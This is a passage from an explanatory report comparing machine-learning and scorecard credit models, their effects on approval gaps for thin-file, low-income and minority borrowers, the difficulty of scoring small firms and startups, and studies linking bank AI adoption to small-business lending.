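Adding cash-flow data to XGBoost brought the total gain in approvals to 3.0 percentage points at the 3 percent cut-off. The extra data contributed much less to this gain than the change of model. Among lower-income people, it reduced approvals from 40.3 to 38.5 percent with logistic regression and from 43.0 to 42.0 percent with XGBoost. With both changes, approvals still rose for lower-income people compared with the original scorecard, but they rose more for people with higher incomes, so the approval gap between the two groups grew from 29.6 to 31.1 points.

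When the researchers combined cash-flow data with a single credit score summarising the bureau record, XGBoost approved fewer people overall than logistic regression at every cut-off. The difference was 0.6 points at the 3 percent cut-off and 2.4 points at the 7 percent cut-off. XGBoost still ranked borrowers slightly better and approved fewer eventual defaulters.

The models that used only cash-flow data are the most relevant to people with little or no credit history. These models had AUCs of 0.782 with logistic regression and 0.799 with XGBoost, but the figures cover the whole sample, and most people in it had substantial credit histories. Only about 2,000 people had no score from the most widely used models, and about 3,000 had a score but no more than two accounts. Zhao and Cochran considered these groups too small for reliable results and reported none for them. They expect cash-flow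 data to help such people more than others, but their study couldn't test this.

The study may overstate what a typical bank would gain from machine learning. The logistic models used a selected set of inputs, whereas XGBoost could use nearly all those available, and many banks restrict their machine-learning models more tightly than the study did to keep them explainable. The test loans also came from the same period as the training loans, so the study didn't test how the models perform when the economy changes. JPMorgan Chase and Capital One supported the research.

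### Results for thick and thin files

Albanesi and Vamossy (2024) report accuracy by file thickness in *Credit Scores*. They used Experian records for a million US households from 2004 to 2015 to predict whether people would fall 90 days behind on any debt within two years. Their model combined boosted trees with a neural network, which learns patterns through layers of simple calculations. They compared it with a widely used commercial credit score.

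The new model's AUC was 0.906, against 0.856 for the credit score. The score was much less accurate for thin files than for thick ones, while the new model's accuracy differed little between them. The researchers also calculated that if people under 30 had the same mix of thick and thin files as older people, the credit score's AUC for them would rise by 0.040 and the new model's by 0.014. By this measure, having more thin files reduced accuracy for young people much less under the new model.

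Albanesi and Vamossy count a file as thin if it covers less than ten years or contains fewer than three types of credit. This definition covers 89 percent of people under 30 and 39 percent of everyone else. Someone with eight years of payments on six credit cards would have a thin file. The results therefore provide little evidence about someone with one card and fourteen months of history.

Better accuracy also raised young people's ranking only modestly, by about 2 percentiles on average, equivalent to about 11 points on the credit score. Low-income people moved up more than 4 percentiles on average. In both groups, those who went on to default moved down. Because percentiles rank borrowers against each other, these average gains meant that other borrowers moved down on average.

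Minority borrowers gained about 1 percentile in the full data, where Albanesi and Vamossy used the racial make-up of ZIP codes as a proxy for race, but lost about 1 percentile in a smaller sample of mortgage borrowers whose race was on record. The researchers attribute the reversal to differences between mortgage borrowers and other people. The proxy may also have contributed, since Bakker and colleagues found that ZIP codes can misrepresent racial differences in scores.

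Albanesi and Vamossy argue that their results contradict Blattner and Nelson's claim that better data matter more than a better model. Their comparison with a commercial score can't settle this, because the two differ in more than statistical method. The commercial score's developers may impose constraints for transparency, and they don't refit it every quarter, whereas Albanesi and Vamossy refit their model that often. In addition, about 8 percent of the records belonged to people who were already at least 90 days behind. Most of them would still be behind in the next quarter, so some of the model's advantage may come from better identifying borrowers who are already in trouble. That would be less useful to a lender deciding on new accounts.

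Kanziga and colleagues come closer to comparing the methods on the same data for people with thin credit files, whom they analysed separately to see whether boosted trees improve predictions more for that group. On survey data from four East African countries, adding the trees to a logistic scorecard raised AUC by 0.015 overall. But the models predicted whether someone had a bank account, because no public African dataset combined loan defaults with the personal characteristics the researchers wanted to study. The patterns that predict having an account may not predict repayment.

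### An audit of a machine-learning lender

The studies discussed so far rely on models that researchers built themselves. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) instead examines 79,251 three-year personal loans that a US fintech platform made in 2019. The platform approved and priced loans automatically, using a machine-learning model that excluded race and sex.

Coots and colleagues compared the returns on loans to different groups. If a lender prices risk accurately and wants the same return from everybody, riskier borrowers should pay enough extra interest to cover their extra losses, and returns should be about equal across groups. A lower return suggests that a group paid too little interest for its risk, and a higher return suggests that it paid too much. Default rates alone can't show whether a group was mispriced, because two groups can default at different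 rates even when the lender has priced both correctly.

The measure was the annualised internal rate of return, the yearly rate at which the present value of the repayments equals the amount lent. It was 7.7 percent on loans to Black borrowers and between 8.3 and 8.8 percent on loans to White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to women returned 9.1 percent and loans to men 8.3 percent. Black borrowers and men therefore seem to have received favourable prices relative to their actual risk. They didn't necessarily pay lower interest rates, because the lender predicted more losses from them.

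The lender's policy of seeking higher returns on riskier loans is unlikely to explain the lower returns on loans to Black borrowers and men. Its target returns were higher for these groups, so the policy should have raised the returns on their loans. The researchers also tested whether these borrowers were better at shopping around. They used 125,345 later applications to estimate what returns would have been if every approved applicant had accepted the first offer, and the gaps remained.

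That pointed to miscalibrated risk predictions. The lender withheld its own risk scores, so Coots and colleagues trained an XGBoost model on the same inputs. Their model underestimated default risk for Black borrowers and slightly overestimated it for women. To check whether the lender's model made similar errors, they compared default rates among borrowers with the same interest rate, since the lender set rates largely by predicted risk. At a given rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers, and women less often than men. This evidence is indirect, but it is consistent with the returns and with the XGBoost model's errors.

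Adding race and sex to the rebuilt model corrected its calibration but barely changed its AUC, which rose from 0.665 to 0.667. It would also have lowered approvals of Black applicants by 3 points, raised their average interest rate by 0.8 points, and raised approvals of women by 1.5 points. US law doesn't allow lenders to use such a model.

The audit doesn't show whether machine learning made these errors larger or smaller, because it includes no scorecard for comparison. Bakker and colleagues found that a commercial credit score also understated the risk of Black borrowers, so the problem isn't limited to this platform. Coots and colleagues inferred race and sex from names and other personal details, examined loan pricing but not refusals, and didn't separate borrowers with extensive credit histories from those with little credit history.

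### A more accurate model with a wider approval gap

*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) provides the clearest recent case of a gap that widened. The data were 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe, where 15.2 percent of borrowers defaulted within twelve months. A neural network had an AUC of 0.792, compared with 0.734 for logistic regression. This gain of 0.058 is about three times the gain FinRegLab found on bureau data.

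The approval rate of a disadvantaged "ethno-socioeconomic" group was 0.67 times that of the comparison group under logistic regression and 0.58 times under the neural network. The lower ratio shows that the group fell further behind, but not that fewer of its members got loans. For example, if lenders approved 60 percent of the comparison group under both models, the disadvantaged group's approval rate would fall from about 40 to 35 percent. If the neural network raised the comparison group's rate from 60 to 70 percent, the disadvantaged group's rate would stay at about 40 percent.

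Neither model used sensitive attributes such as ethnicity. The wider gap could come from flexibility, triangulation or both. Among people who would have repaid, logistic regression already approved members of the group about 16 percentage points less often than others. Alcarva also tested changes to the models to reduce the gap, and these removed most of the disadvantage with a small loss of accuracy.

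### Why the results differ

There is no reason to expect machine learning to affect approvals the same way everywhere, so the apparently opposite findings of the mortgage study and Alcarva need not conflict. A flexible model spreads predictions further apart. Whether a group gains depends on where its members were relative to the cut-off and which of them the old model had scored inaccurately. FinRegLab's results changed direction between a prime and a subprime cut-off, even though the people and the models were the same.

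The gain from machine learning probably also depends on how detailed the data is. The gain in AUC was only about 0.006 in the mortgage study, which summarized credit history as a single score, and 0.018 when FinRegLab gave XGBoost the full bureau records. When FinRegLab replaced those records with a credit score, XGBoost's advantage over logistic regression fell to 0.002, even with cash-flow data included. A lender that buys a ready-made credit score may therefore gain little by feeding it into a machine-learning model.

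| Study | Comparison | Groups reported | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuster and colleagues | Logistic regression, same data | Race | Approvals narrower, interest rates wider |
| Zhao and Cochran | Logistic regression, same data | Past payment problems, income, race | Approvals by race and income narrower at 3%, wider at 7% |
| Albanesi and Vamossy | Commercial credit score | File thickness, age, income, race | Accuracy gaps narrower |
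| Kanziga and colleagues | Logistic regression, same data | File thickness and personal characteristics | Unclear, because the outcome was not loan default |
| Alcarva | Logistic regression, same data | One disadvantaged group | Approvals wider |
| Coots and colleagues | None | Race, sex | Not measured |

Only two of these studies report results by how much credit history borrowers have. One used a commercial score as its benchmark and defined a thin file very broadly, and the other didn't predict loan repayment. Race, income and age are weak substitutes for the length of a credit record. Many Black and low-income borrowers have long records, and many people with short records are neither Black nor low-income. The studies that compare a scorecard with machine learning on the same loans therefore don't show what would happen to a borrower with little credit history, such as the 23-year-old.

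Boosted trees may make somewhat more accurate predictions for people like her, because they can treat a card near its limit differently in a new credit file than in an old one. But this could raise or lower her predicted risk, and two newcomers with identical files will still get the same prediction.

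## Why are small firms and startups harder to score, and how do they fare?

Suppose the 23-year-old wants to open a bakery and asks a bank for $100,000. The bank must now judge both her own short record and the bakery's empty one. Even an established small firm gives a lender less standard data than a typical consumer does, and the data varies more from firm to firm.

### What the lender can't see

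Large listed companies publish accounts that an outside auditor has checked. Most small US firms don't have to hire an auditor, and the fee could cancel out the benefit of a small loan, so the bank gets tax returns and figures that the owner prepared. These are harder to interpret when the owner mixes household and business spending. A startup that hasn't opened yet can offer only projections.

Records of trade credit would help lenders score small firms. A supplier that delivers flour to a bakery and waits 30 days for payment is in effect a lender, and its records show whether the bakery pays on time. Some suppliers pass these records to business credit bureaus such as Dun & Bradstreet, but many don't. A new bakery that has to pay on delivery builds no such record, however reliable it is.

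A few months of trading are also weak evidence of whether a firm is sound. Suppose the bakery's true average profit is $2,000 a month, with a standard deviation of $5,000 from month to month. If the months are independent, it has a 16 percent chance of making a loss over its first six months. Over five years, the chance is about 0.1 percent.

The lender may also have few comparable firms to learn from. If it sorts 5,000 past business loans by 20 industries, five age bands and five sizes, it has 500 groups with an average of ten loans each. With a 5 percent default rate, about 60 percent of groups of ten loans would contain no defaults. The lender has to merge groups to estimate risk, so its prediction for a new bakery may rest mostly on older restaurants and shops.

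### Business scores and the owner's score

Dun & Bradstreet's PAYDEX, a widely used business score, runs from 1 to 100 and measures how promptly a firm pays its suppliers. Paying on the due date earns 80, and paying 30 days late earns 50. The score is an average weighted by bill size. If a bakery pays $9,000 of flour bills on time and a $1,000 repair bill 30 days late, it scores 77. If it pays the flour bills 30 days late and the repair bill on time, it scores 53. One disputed invoice can therefore greatly change the score of a firm with few suppliers on record.

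Other business scores use a statistical model to predict default or serious late payment. Typical inputs are the firm's payments to suppliers, court judgments, claims on its assets, and its industry, size and age. Blended scores add the owner's personal credit file, and sometimes figures from the credit application and the firm's accounts.

Credit models predict small firms' risk considerably better when they include the owner's personal credit data. *The role of personal credit in small business risk assessment*, a study in the Journal of Risk Model Validation, compared models built on different data. With only basic facts about the business, AUC was about 0.78. Adding the firm's own credit accounts and late payments raised it to about 0.79, and adding the owner's personal credit data raised it above 0.83 in the best models. The gain from the owner's data amounts to roughly 40 more correctly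 ordered pairs in every thousand, more than twice what Zhao and Cochran gained from boosted trees on consumer data. The owner's credit score, debts and recent credit applications were among the strongest predictors.

It makes sense for lenders to consider the owner's personal credit when scoring a very small firm. Owners of these firms often pay business bills with their own money, and many have personally guaranteed the loan. A lender can also get a personal score cheaply and in seconds.

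But the personal score is a poor substitute when the owner also has little credit history, which particularly disadvantages younger owners. Howell, Matsumoto and Cochran (2025) note in *Sharpening the Focus* that some founders damage their personal credit while starting a business. Their scores can stay low even if the firm is now doing well.

In loans from two fintech lenders, Howell and colleagues found that owners' personal credit scores predicted default less well among young firms whose owners scored under 700. This may partly be a selection effect, since an owner who got a loan despite a low score probably had other strengths.

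### The SBA drops its official score

The US Small Business Administration (SBA) guarantees part of the loans that banks and other lenders make under its main programme, 7(a). For loans of up to $350,000, it used to screen applicants with FICO's Small Business Scoring Service score, a blended score from 0 to 300. According to Nav's *SBA to Sunset FICO SBSS for Small Loans*, the SBA raised the minimum from 140 to 155 in 2020 and to 165 in June 2025. Applicants who scored below the minimum faced a more detailed review, not an automatic refusal.

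The SBA stopped using the score for these loans on March 1, 2026. Under SBA's *Sunset of SBSS Score for 7(a) Small Loans* (2026), lenders must assess applicants much as they do for similar loans without an SBA guarantee. They may use a scoring model that combines data on the firm and its guarantors if their regulator permits it, but the model can't rely solely on consumer credit scores.

Lenders must also check that the firm earns enough to cover its debts:

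debt service coverage = operating cash flow ÷ annual payments on all business debt

The ratio has to be at least 1.10. At 10.9 percent interest over ten years, a $100,000 loan costs about $16,460 a year, so the bakery would need operating cash flow of about $18,110 if it had no other debt.

The rule makes some allowance for startups. The bakery can use projections, with supporting assumptions, that show it reaching a ratio of 1.10 within a year of getting the money. Lenders normally have to review two months of bank statements, but the SBA waives this for a firm that isn't yet operating and has no business debts. Applicants who fall short of the ratio can still apply under the procedures for standard 7(a) loans or for SBA Express, a separate type of guaranteed loan whose scoring rules haven't changed.

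The new rules could help an owner with a good plan and a short credit file. But judging a plan takes staff time, and that cost is hardest to recover on small loans. Lenders can still set stricter standards of their own.

### From loan officers to scores

Payment records, accounts and credit scores are hard information, which a lender can store as standard data and send to anyone in the bank. Soft information comes from contact with the borrower. A loan officer may learn that a 23-year-old seeking a loan for her bakery ran another bakery's kitchen for three years, or that she can't explain her own cost estimates. Head office can't easily check what the officer learned, so soft information is most useful when the person who meets the applicant also has a say in the decision.

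Until the 1990s, US banks mostly left decisions on small-business loans to loan officers. In the mid-1990s, Fair Isaac (now FICO) introduced a small-business score built on pooled data from large banks. The owner's personal credit history strongly predicted whether a small loan would be repaid, so banks could decide quickly and cheaply.

Early research linked credit scoring to more small-business lending. In *The Effect of Credit Scoring on Small-Business Lending* (2001), Frame, Srinivasan and Woosley linked scoring at large US banking organisations to an 8.4 percent increase in small-business loans as a share of the portfolio. In *Credit Scoring and the Availability, Price, and Risk of Small Business Credit* (2005), Berger, Frame and Miller also linked scoring to more lending in loans under $100,000, with higher average prices and risk. They thought that banks were lending to riskier firms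 that would otherwise have got no loan.

This history shows that automated scoring doesn't always shut out small borrowers. But banks that already wanted to expand small-business lending may have been more likely to adopt scoring. Small loans also don't necessarily go to young firms, so startups may not have shared in the growth.

Scoring later spread to smaller banks, often in a simpler form. In *The Surprising Use of Credit Scoring in Small Business Lending by Community Banks* (2011), Berger, Cowan and Frame found that these banks tended to use the owner's consumer score rather than a business score.

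### Which banks lend to startups?

Most US banks still don't let a model decide on business loans by itself. In a Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation survey reported by deBanked (2024), 10 percent of banks had a scoring system that could at least partly automate some business lending other than credit cards. Three percent used one to approve loans automatically, and under 1 percent would do so for a $250,000 loan. According to Orrick, using soft information helps community banks serve a wider range of firms, including startups.

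The FDIC's *Small Business Lending Survey* (2024) gives more detail on startups, using 2022 responses from about 1,300 banks. That is more than a quarter of all US banks, according to the FDIC's announcement. Each bank used its own definition of a startup, and those that defined it by age set the limit at 1.9 years on average.

Overall, 34 percent of banks did not typically lend to startups. The share was 45 percent among banks that ranked credit scores as the most important part of an application for a $25,000 loan, and 30 percent among the others.

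| Type of bank | Share that typically lends to startups |
|---|---|
| All banks | 66% |
| Credit scores matter most for a $25,000 loan | 55% |
| Something else matters most | 70% |
| Often or always requires a personal score | 66% |
| Doesn't often require a personal score | 79% |
| No meetings with decision-makers, no SBA loans | 26% |
| Meetings, no SBA loans | 65% |
| SBA loans, no meetings | 56% |
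| Meetings and SBA loans | 74% |

Small banks were more likely than large ones to lend to startups (66 percent against 54 percent). They also relied more on meetings between applicants and decision-makers, which 89 percent of small banks and 39 percent of large banks held. Large banks seemed to rely more on guarantees. Among banks that lent to startups, 55 percent of large ones and 22 percent of small ones made at least half of those loans with a government guarantee.

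The FDIC also estimated how each practice was related to startup lending, holding the others constant. Banks that ranked credit scores first were 14 percentage points less likely to lend to startups, and banks that usually required a personal score were 11 points less likely. Banks that held meetings were 19 points more likely. The remaining difference between large and small banks was 3 points and not statistically significant, so how a bank judges applicants seems to matter more than its size.

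That still doesn't prove that relying on scores causes banks to avoid startups. A bank that has decided to lend only to established firms has less need to meet applicants and can rely on credit records, because its applicants have them. The figures are also shares of banks, not of loans, so the 54 percent of large banks that lend to startups may make more startup loans in total than the 66 percent of small banks that do.

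In the FDIC's 2016 survey, 79 percent of banks lent to startups, compared with 66 percent in a later survey. The drop may not be real, because the FDIC first asked whether banks ever made such loans and later asked whether they typically did.

### What happens when small firms apply

In the Federal Reserve Banks' survey from late 2025, about half of firms had their funding needs met, either because they received all the financing they sought or because they didn't need any. Another 34 percent applied but didn't get the full amount, and 15 percent needed money but didn't apply.

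Lenders fully approved about half of all applicants for loans, credit lines or cash advances, but older and larger firms did better. The Federal Reserve Banks' *2026 Firms in Focus* (2026) puts the full-approval rate at 63 percent for firms at least 21 years old, and the Banks' companion figures by revenue put it at 76 percent for firms with revenue above $10 million. Large banks were less likely than other lenders to approve firms with revenue under $1 million.

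Results also varied by lender. The last column gives the share of borrowers who paid more than they had expected.

| Lender | Fully approved | Partly approved | Denied | Cost higher than expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small banks | 57% | 23% | 20% | 37% |
| Large banks | 43% | 26% | 31% | 32% |
| Online lenders | 38% | 39% | 23% | 60% |

Online lenders refused a smaller share of their applicants than large banks did, even though those applicants were riskier. However, they more often approved only part of the amount requested. The Federal Reserve Banks found that lenders fully approved 71 percent of applicants for vehicle or equipment loans, compared with 37 percent of applicants for ordinary business loans. This may be partly because vehicles and equipment can serve as collateral, but the two kinds of loan also attract different applicants.

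A good credit score didn't guarantee full approval. FRED's *Small Business Credit Survey*, a data series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, classes a firm as low-risk if the owner reports a personal score of at least 720 or a business score of at least 80, and takes the worse rating if the firm uses both. In the survey, lenders fully approved 60 percent of low-risk applicants in 2025, down from 73 percent in 2019. Many lenders therefore seem to want more evidence than a score can give. Among applicants that weren't fully approved, 30 percent gave a low credit score as a reason, 37 percent said they already had too much debt and 46 percent said the lender's requirements were too strict.

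Financing conditions for small firms haven't eased much since the survey. Coleman (2026) reports in *Main Street Monday* that the Federal Reserve described them in July as "somewhat restrictive". Small firms used credit cards more in the first half of 2026 as lenders made fewer ordinary loans.

The broad trend is similar abroad. EntreWorks' *Small Business Finance* reports that small firms' access to finance is improving, but credit is still more expensive and harder to get than before the pandemic. It is summarising the 2026 scoreboard of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Such a trend can reflect interest rates and the economy as much as how lenders judge young firms, so it is weak evidence about startups in particular.

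### Real risk and missing information

Startups are riskier than older firms, and better data wouldn't change that. Figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics have long shown that about one in five new businesses closes in its first year and nearly half close within five years. That works out to about 11 percent of the surviving firms closing in each of the second to fifth years. Some owners sell up, retire or pay off their debts before closing, so not every closure is a default. But a lender that makes a five-year loan to a new firm still faces a higher risk that the business won't be there to repay it.

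This is why lenders set minimum time-in-business rules, which Howell and colleagues say banks have increasingly tightened since the 2008 financial crisis. A lender that requires two years of trading avoids the period when closures are most common and gets two years of accounts to examine. The rule is cheap to apply, but it rejects a one-year-old bakery with full order books as readily as one about to run out of cash.

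Startups can have lower approval rates both because they are riskier and because lenders have less information about them. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with a default risk above 6 percent. It has 100 established applicants, 90 with a 3 percent risk and 10 with a 21 percent risk. Their long records let the lender tell them apart, so it approves 90. It also has 100 startup applicants, 50 at each level of risk, but can't tell which is which. Their average risk is 12 percent, so it refuses them all. If it knew each startup's true risk, it would approve 50. Of the 90-point gap in approval rates, 40 points come from higher real risk and 50 from missing information.

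A survey would show only the approval rates of 90 percent and zero. The Federal Reserve Banks note that their approval figures aren't adjusted for profitability, credit risk or other signs of creditworthiness. Adjusting for credit scores wouldn't fully solve the problem, because a young firm's score may be inaccurate. The approval figures also miss some of the effect of strict lending rules, because about 4 percent of all firms needed money but didn't apply, expecting a refusal.

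Isolating the effect of a model is even harder. A business owner usually doesn't know whether a loan officer, a scorecard or a machine-learning model made the decision, and often more than one of them played a part. The FDIC asked banks about their methods, but not how the same applicants would have fared under a different method. Researchers could get closer to an answer by comparing similar banks before and after some of them adopt a new model.

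## Do banks that use AI lend less to small firms?

The bank considering the bakery's request may use AI to detect fraud or answer customers' questions as well as to score loans. Studies of whole banks usually can't separate these uses, so "AI" in this section covers more than the scoring models compared earlier. Two such studies of US banks seem to disagree. One links AI to a smaller share of lending going to small firms, and the other links it to more lending to distant small firms.

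### A smaller share of the loan book

*How AI Adoption Might Affect Bank Lending* (Avaradi, Halbersleben, Liu and Spiegel, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco letter, measures banks' AI adoption by how often they asked for AI skills in online job advertisements. It matches the advertisements to Call Reports, the quarterly accounts banks file with regulators, for 1,006 banks from 2021 to 2025.

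Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Bank AI use was linked to a smaller share of small-business lending* that small-business and farm loans made up 12 percent of lending at banks with above-average AI hiring and 21 percent at the others. Among small banks, meaning those with less than $10 billion in assets, the shares were 13.3 and 21.4 percent. The gap is nearly as wide among small banks as in the whole sample, so it isn't just a difference between giant banks and community banks. But the small-bank group includes both banks with $200 million in assets and banks almost 50 times that size, and the larger ones are probably more likely to advertise for AI staff.

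The high-AI group among small banks must also be a small minority, since 84 percent of small banks had never advertised an AI job. Call Reports generally define a small-business loan as one of $1 million or less, whatever the size of the firm, so a $2 million loan to a growing chain of bakeries isn't counted.

The averages compare different banks, so they can't show by themselves that any bank cut its small-business share after adopting AI. Nordqvist points out that banks with complicated loan books may have more reason to invest in AI. A bank that mostly finances office towers and large companies would then have a low small-business share and many AI vacancies, even if neither caused the other.

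Such comparisons can be misleading about the effects of AI, as the profit figures show. The high-AI banks' average return on assets was about 0.38 percentage points higher. *The Innovation Tax* (2026), a study of generative AI at US banks, also found that adopters were more productive than other banks. But when it compared each adopter's change in profits with the change at a weighted mix of similar banks, it found that adoption lowered the return on assets by 0.46 percentage points. It suggests that strong banks adopt AI first and then spend heavily on equipment and staff. That study measured adoption differently, so it doesn't refute the San Francisco figure. But in small-business lending too, the gap between banks could be a poor guide to how adopting AI changes a bank's lending.

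### Why AI might favour larger loans

Avaradi and colleagues suggest that current AI tools help banks most with hard information, such as credit scores and financial statements. Small-business loans depend more on soft information from contact with the owner. AI would therefore make other lending, including complex loans to larger borrowers, cheaper or easier by comparison.

Suppose a bank can make a $1 million loan to an established manufacturer or ten $100,000 loans to new local firms. After funding costs and expected losses, it earns 2 percent on the large loan and 4 percent on the small ones. Reviewing the manufacturer's accounts costs $10,000, while visiting and assessing each new firm costs $2,500. The bank then clears 1.0 percent on the large loan and 1.5 percent on the small ones. If AI cuts the review costs to $3,000 and $2,400, the bank clears 1.7 percent on the large loan and 1.6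 percent on the small ones.

Small loans have become slightly more profitable, but they are no longer the bank's best option. If the bank has only $1 million to lend, the manufacturer gets it. If the bank can raise more money, it will make both kinds of loan, and the small firms will lose nothing even though their share of the bank's lending falls.

This explanation is plausible, but Avaradi and colleagues didn't test it on individual loans. AI might also turn some soft information into hard information. Slides for *The value of Man in AI and Man*, a study of a fintech lender, raise the possibility that a model with enough inputs picks up facts correlated with what a loan officer would learn in person. The lender's model uses 20,000 variables. A new bakery would have no data for many of them, so such a model is more likely to help firms that already have plenty of data.

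### More lending to distant firms

The second study uses the same distinction but looks at where the borrowers are. A bank usually has less soft information about a firm far from its branches. If AI makes up for the missing information, banks that use it should lend more to distant firms.

Piao, Wang and Weng (2025), in the Census Bureau working paper *U.S. Banks' Artificial Intelligence and Small Business Lending*, linked confidential answers to a government survey of businesses' technology with records of small-business lending. Banks that made greater use of AI lent significantly more to distant borrowers, and those borrowers defaulted less often than distant borrowers at other banks. The effect on lending was stronger in counties where credit was scarcer and where more small businesses had minority owners.

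Piao and colleagues found no similar effect for cloud systems, other software or hardware. This helps rule out the simplest alternative explanation, that modern, well-run banks both buy new technology and lend to more distant borrowers. But a bank might also decide to expand across the country and buy AI to help it do so, in which case the decision to expand would explain at least part of the extra lending.

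Some of the results have changed between versions of the paper:

| Finding | Version online in February 2026 | Version online in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banks using AI | 14% in 2017, 43% in 2019 | 11% on average, 2017 to 2022 |
| Lending to distant firms | Higher | Higher |
| Defaults by distant firms | Lower | Lower |
| Interest rates for distant firms | Lower | Higher |

The two adoption figures are hard to reconcile. If 43 percent of banks used AI in 2019 and adoption then held steady, the average over the six years would be about a third. The researchers must have changed the sample, the definition or the weighting. The later figure seems more believable for lending because it is close to the FDIC's 10 percent for banks that could automate some business lending.

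The reversal on interest rates matters more to borrowers. The February abstract reported lower interest rates and fewer defaults, which suggested that banks were finding good borrowers and passing on some of the savings. In the newer version, distant borrowers default less but pay higher rates. With the funding cost and recovery rate used earlier, a fall in the default rate from 5 to 3 percent should lower a lender's break-even interest rate from 8.4 to 7.0 percent. A bank that charges more is either covering other higher costs or keeping the savings.

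Banks may be able to keep it because these borrowers have few other offers. That would fit the stronger effect in counties where credit is scarce. Piao told the ABA Banking Journal (2025) that AI, carefully used, can help banks lend in underserved regions without lowering loan quality. The results on defaults still support that, but the results no longer show cheaper loans. A firm that would otherwise have got no loan could still be better off.

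Branch closures can also increase the distance between a bank and its borrowers. The FDIC reports that the number of US bank branches fell by 12 percent between 2017 and 2022, and that large banks closed about a fifth of theirs. A bank that closes its only branch in a county but keeps its customers there is now farther from them, even if it has lent to no one new. If heavy AI users closed more branches than other banks, this could account for some of the increase in distance, depending on how the researchers measured it.

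For most banks, small-business lending is still local. About four in five banks define their small-business market by where their branches are, and this market extends 40 miles from a branch on average, according to deBanked's summary of the FDIC's survey. The FDIC also cites evidence that the average distance between most banks and their small-business borrowers hasn't changed, and other research suggesting that technology is making location less important. Both could be right if only a small minority of banks use AI to lend further away.

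### Using distance to AI vendors as a natural experiment

Banks choose whether to adopt AI, so a simple comparison between banks that use it and banks that don't can mix up the effect of AI with the reasons for adopting it. In the earlier version, Piao and colleagues tried to solve this with an instrumental variable, something that affects whether a bank uses AI but has no other connection to its lending. They used the bank's distance from companies that sell AI. A bank near a vendor may find it easier to hear about a product, see it demonstrated and get help installing it.

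In its simplest form, the calculation is

effect of AI = extra distant lending by banks near vendors ÷ extra AI use among banks near vendors

Suppose 30 percent of banks near vendors use AI, compared with 20 percent of banks further away. Banks near vendors lend an average of $10.2 million to distant firms, and the others lend an average of $10 million. If AI is the only reason for the difference, banks that adopted it because of a nearby vendor lent an average of $2 million more as a result, which is the $0.2 million difference in lending divided by the 10 percentage point difference in AI use.

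The method requires that being near a vendor noticeably increases AI use. Researchers can check that in their data. It also requires that nothing else about being near a vendor affects distant lending, once they have adjusted for the differences they can measure. They can't fully check that, and there are several ways it could fail:

- AI companies cluster in big technology centres. Banks there may face more competition at home and look for borrowers elsewhere.
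- Those banks can hire skilled staff more easily, and may have more fintech partners that bring in customers from other places.
- Vendors may open offices near banks that are already expanding.

Even a small problem of this kind has a large effect on the answer, because the calculation divides by the difference in AI use. The smaller that difference, the larger the possible error. If competition at home accounted for $0.1 million of the $0.2 million in the example, the true effect of AI would be $1 million per bank, half the method's estimate.

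The method also measures the effect only for banks whose decision to adopt AI depended on having a vendor nearby. This excludes a giant bank with its own AI laboratory, which would have adopted AI anyway. The earlier abstract called the effect on distant lending "likely causal". The September 2026 abstract doesn't mention the instrument, so for now it is safer to treat the link between AI and distant lending as a correlation.

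### Who counts as an AI user?

The two studies may cover quite different banks. A bank that builds its own models advertises for people to build them, while a bank that buys a finished product may never do so but could still report in a survey that it uses AI. Avaradi and colleagues write that smaller banks struggle to pay for AI investment, attract skilled workers, get the necessary data and replace old computer systems. Those are good reasons to buy from a vendor, and Piao and colleagues' instrument works only if vendors affect banks' use of AI.

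| Researchers | Measure | Level reported | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avaradi and colleagues | Share of job advertisements asking for AI skills | 8.86% at large banks and 1.15% at small ones, end of 2025 | Misses bought-in software |
| Piao and colleagues | Answers to a government technology survey | 11% of banks on average, 2017 to 2022 | Depends on what the respondent counts as AI |
| FDIC | Banks' answers about financial technology in small-business lending | About half using or considering it, 2022 | Includes much that isn't AI |

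Job advertisements are also an erratic measure of AI use at small banks. A community bank that advertises ten jobs in a year, one of them for a data scientist, has an AI share of 10 percent, which is higher than the average at the largest banks.

A bank can use AI heavily without using it to decide on loans. According to RegReport's *Half of banks using financial technology in lending to deal with compliance* (2024), banks in the FDIC's survey mostly used financial technology to comply with regulations, manage data and service loans they had already approved. Nearly all of them emphasised personal contact with small-business customers. If the same is true of AI, a bank's overall use of AI is a poor guide to how the bank would judge the bakery, and a link between AI hiring and small-business lending may have nothing to do with credit scoring.

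### Automated lending with no credit risk

The Paycheck Protection Program, the US government's pandemic loan scheme for small firms, provides evidence on the effects of automation apart from predicting default. In a 2024 Journal of Finance article, Sabrina Howell, Theresa Kuchler and colleagues found that Black-owned firms got their loans under the scheme mainly from automated fintech lenders, especially in areas with more racial hostility. When traditional banks automated their loan processing, they lent more to Black-owned firms under the scheme. This before-and-after comparison is the more useful evidence because it doesn't rely on fintech lenders and banks having similar customers.

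The researchers suggest three causes: automation makes small loans worthwhile, lets a bank reach firms further away, and removes decisions in which staff could discriminate. The fees illustrate the first cause. In 2020 the government paid lenders 5 percent of the amount on loans of up to $350,000, so a $20,000 loan earned $1,000. If the paperwork took $900 of staff time, the lender made only $100, and a lender short of staff would serve larger firms first. Software that did the same work for $100 would leave the lender $900 and free up staff. Howell and colleagues found that differences in how firms applied, their existing bank relationships, their performance and fraud couldn't fully explain the results.

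But the government guaranteed these loans in full, so lenders had to check documents and eligibility but didn't need to predict who would repay. The study therefore tests automated processing, not risk scoring. It suggests that a small firm can gain when a computer handles its application, particularly if staff would have treated the owner unfairly or ignored a small request. In ordinary lending, the computer would also have to estimate the bakery's risk, and the owner's short credit history would matter again.

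### How one bank could fit both findings

Suppose a bank lends $1 billion before it adopts AI and $1.92 billion a few years later, with the following changes:

| Type of loan | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Small firms nearby | $180 million | $170 million |
| Small firms far away | $30 million | $60 million |
| All other loans | $790 million | $1,690 million |
| Small-firm share | 21% | 12% |

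Small firms' share of the bank's lending falls from 21 to 12 percent, as in the comparison between low-AI and high-AI banks. Lending to distant small firms doubles, which fits Piao and colleagues' results. The bank lends $20 million more to small firms in total, but $10 million less to those nearby. Reporting only the fall in share or only the rise in distant lending would give the wrong impression of how small firms fared at this bank.

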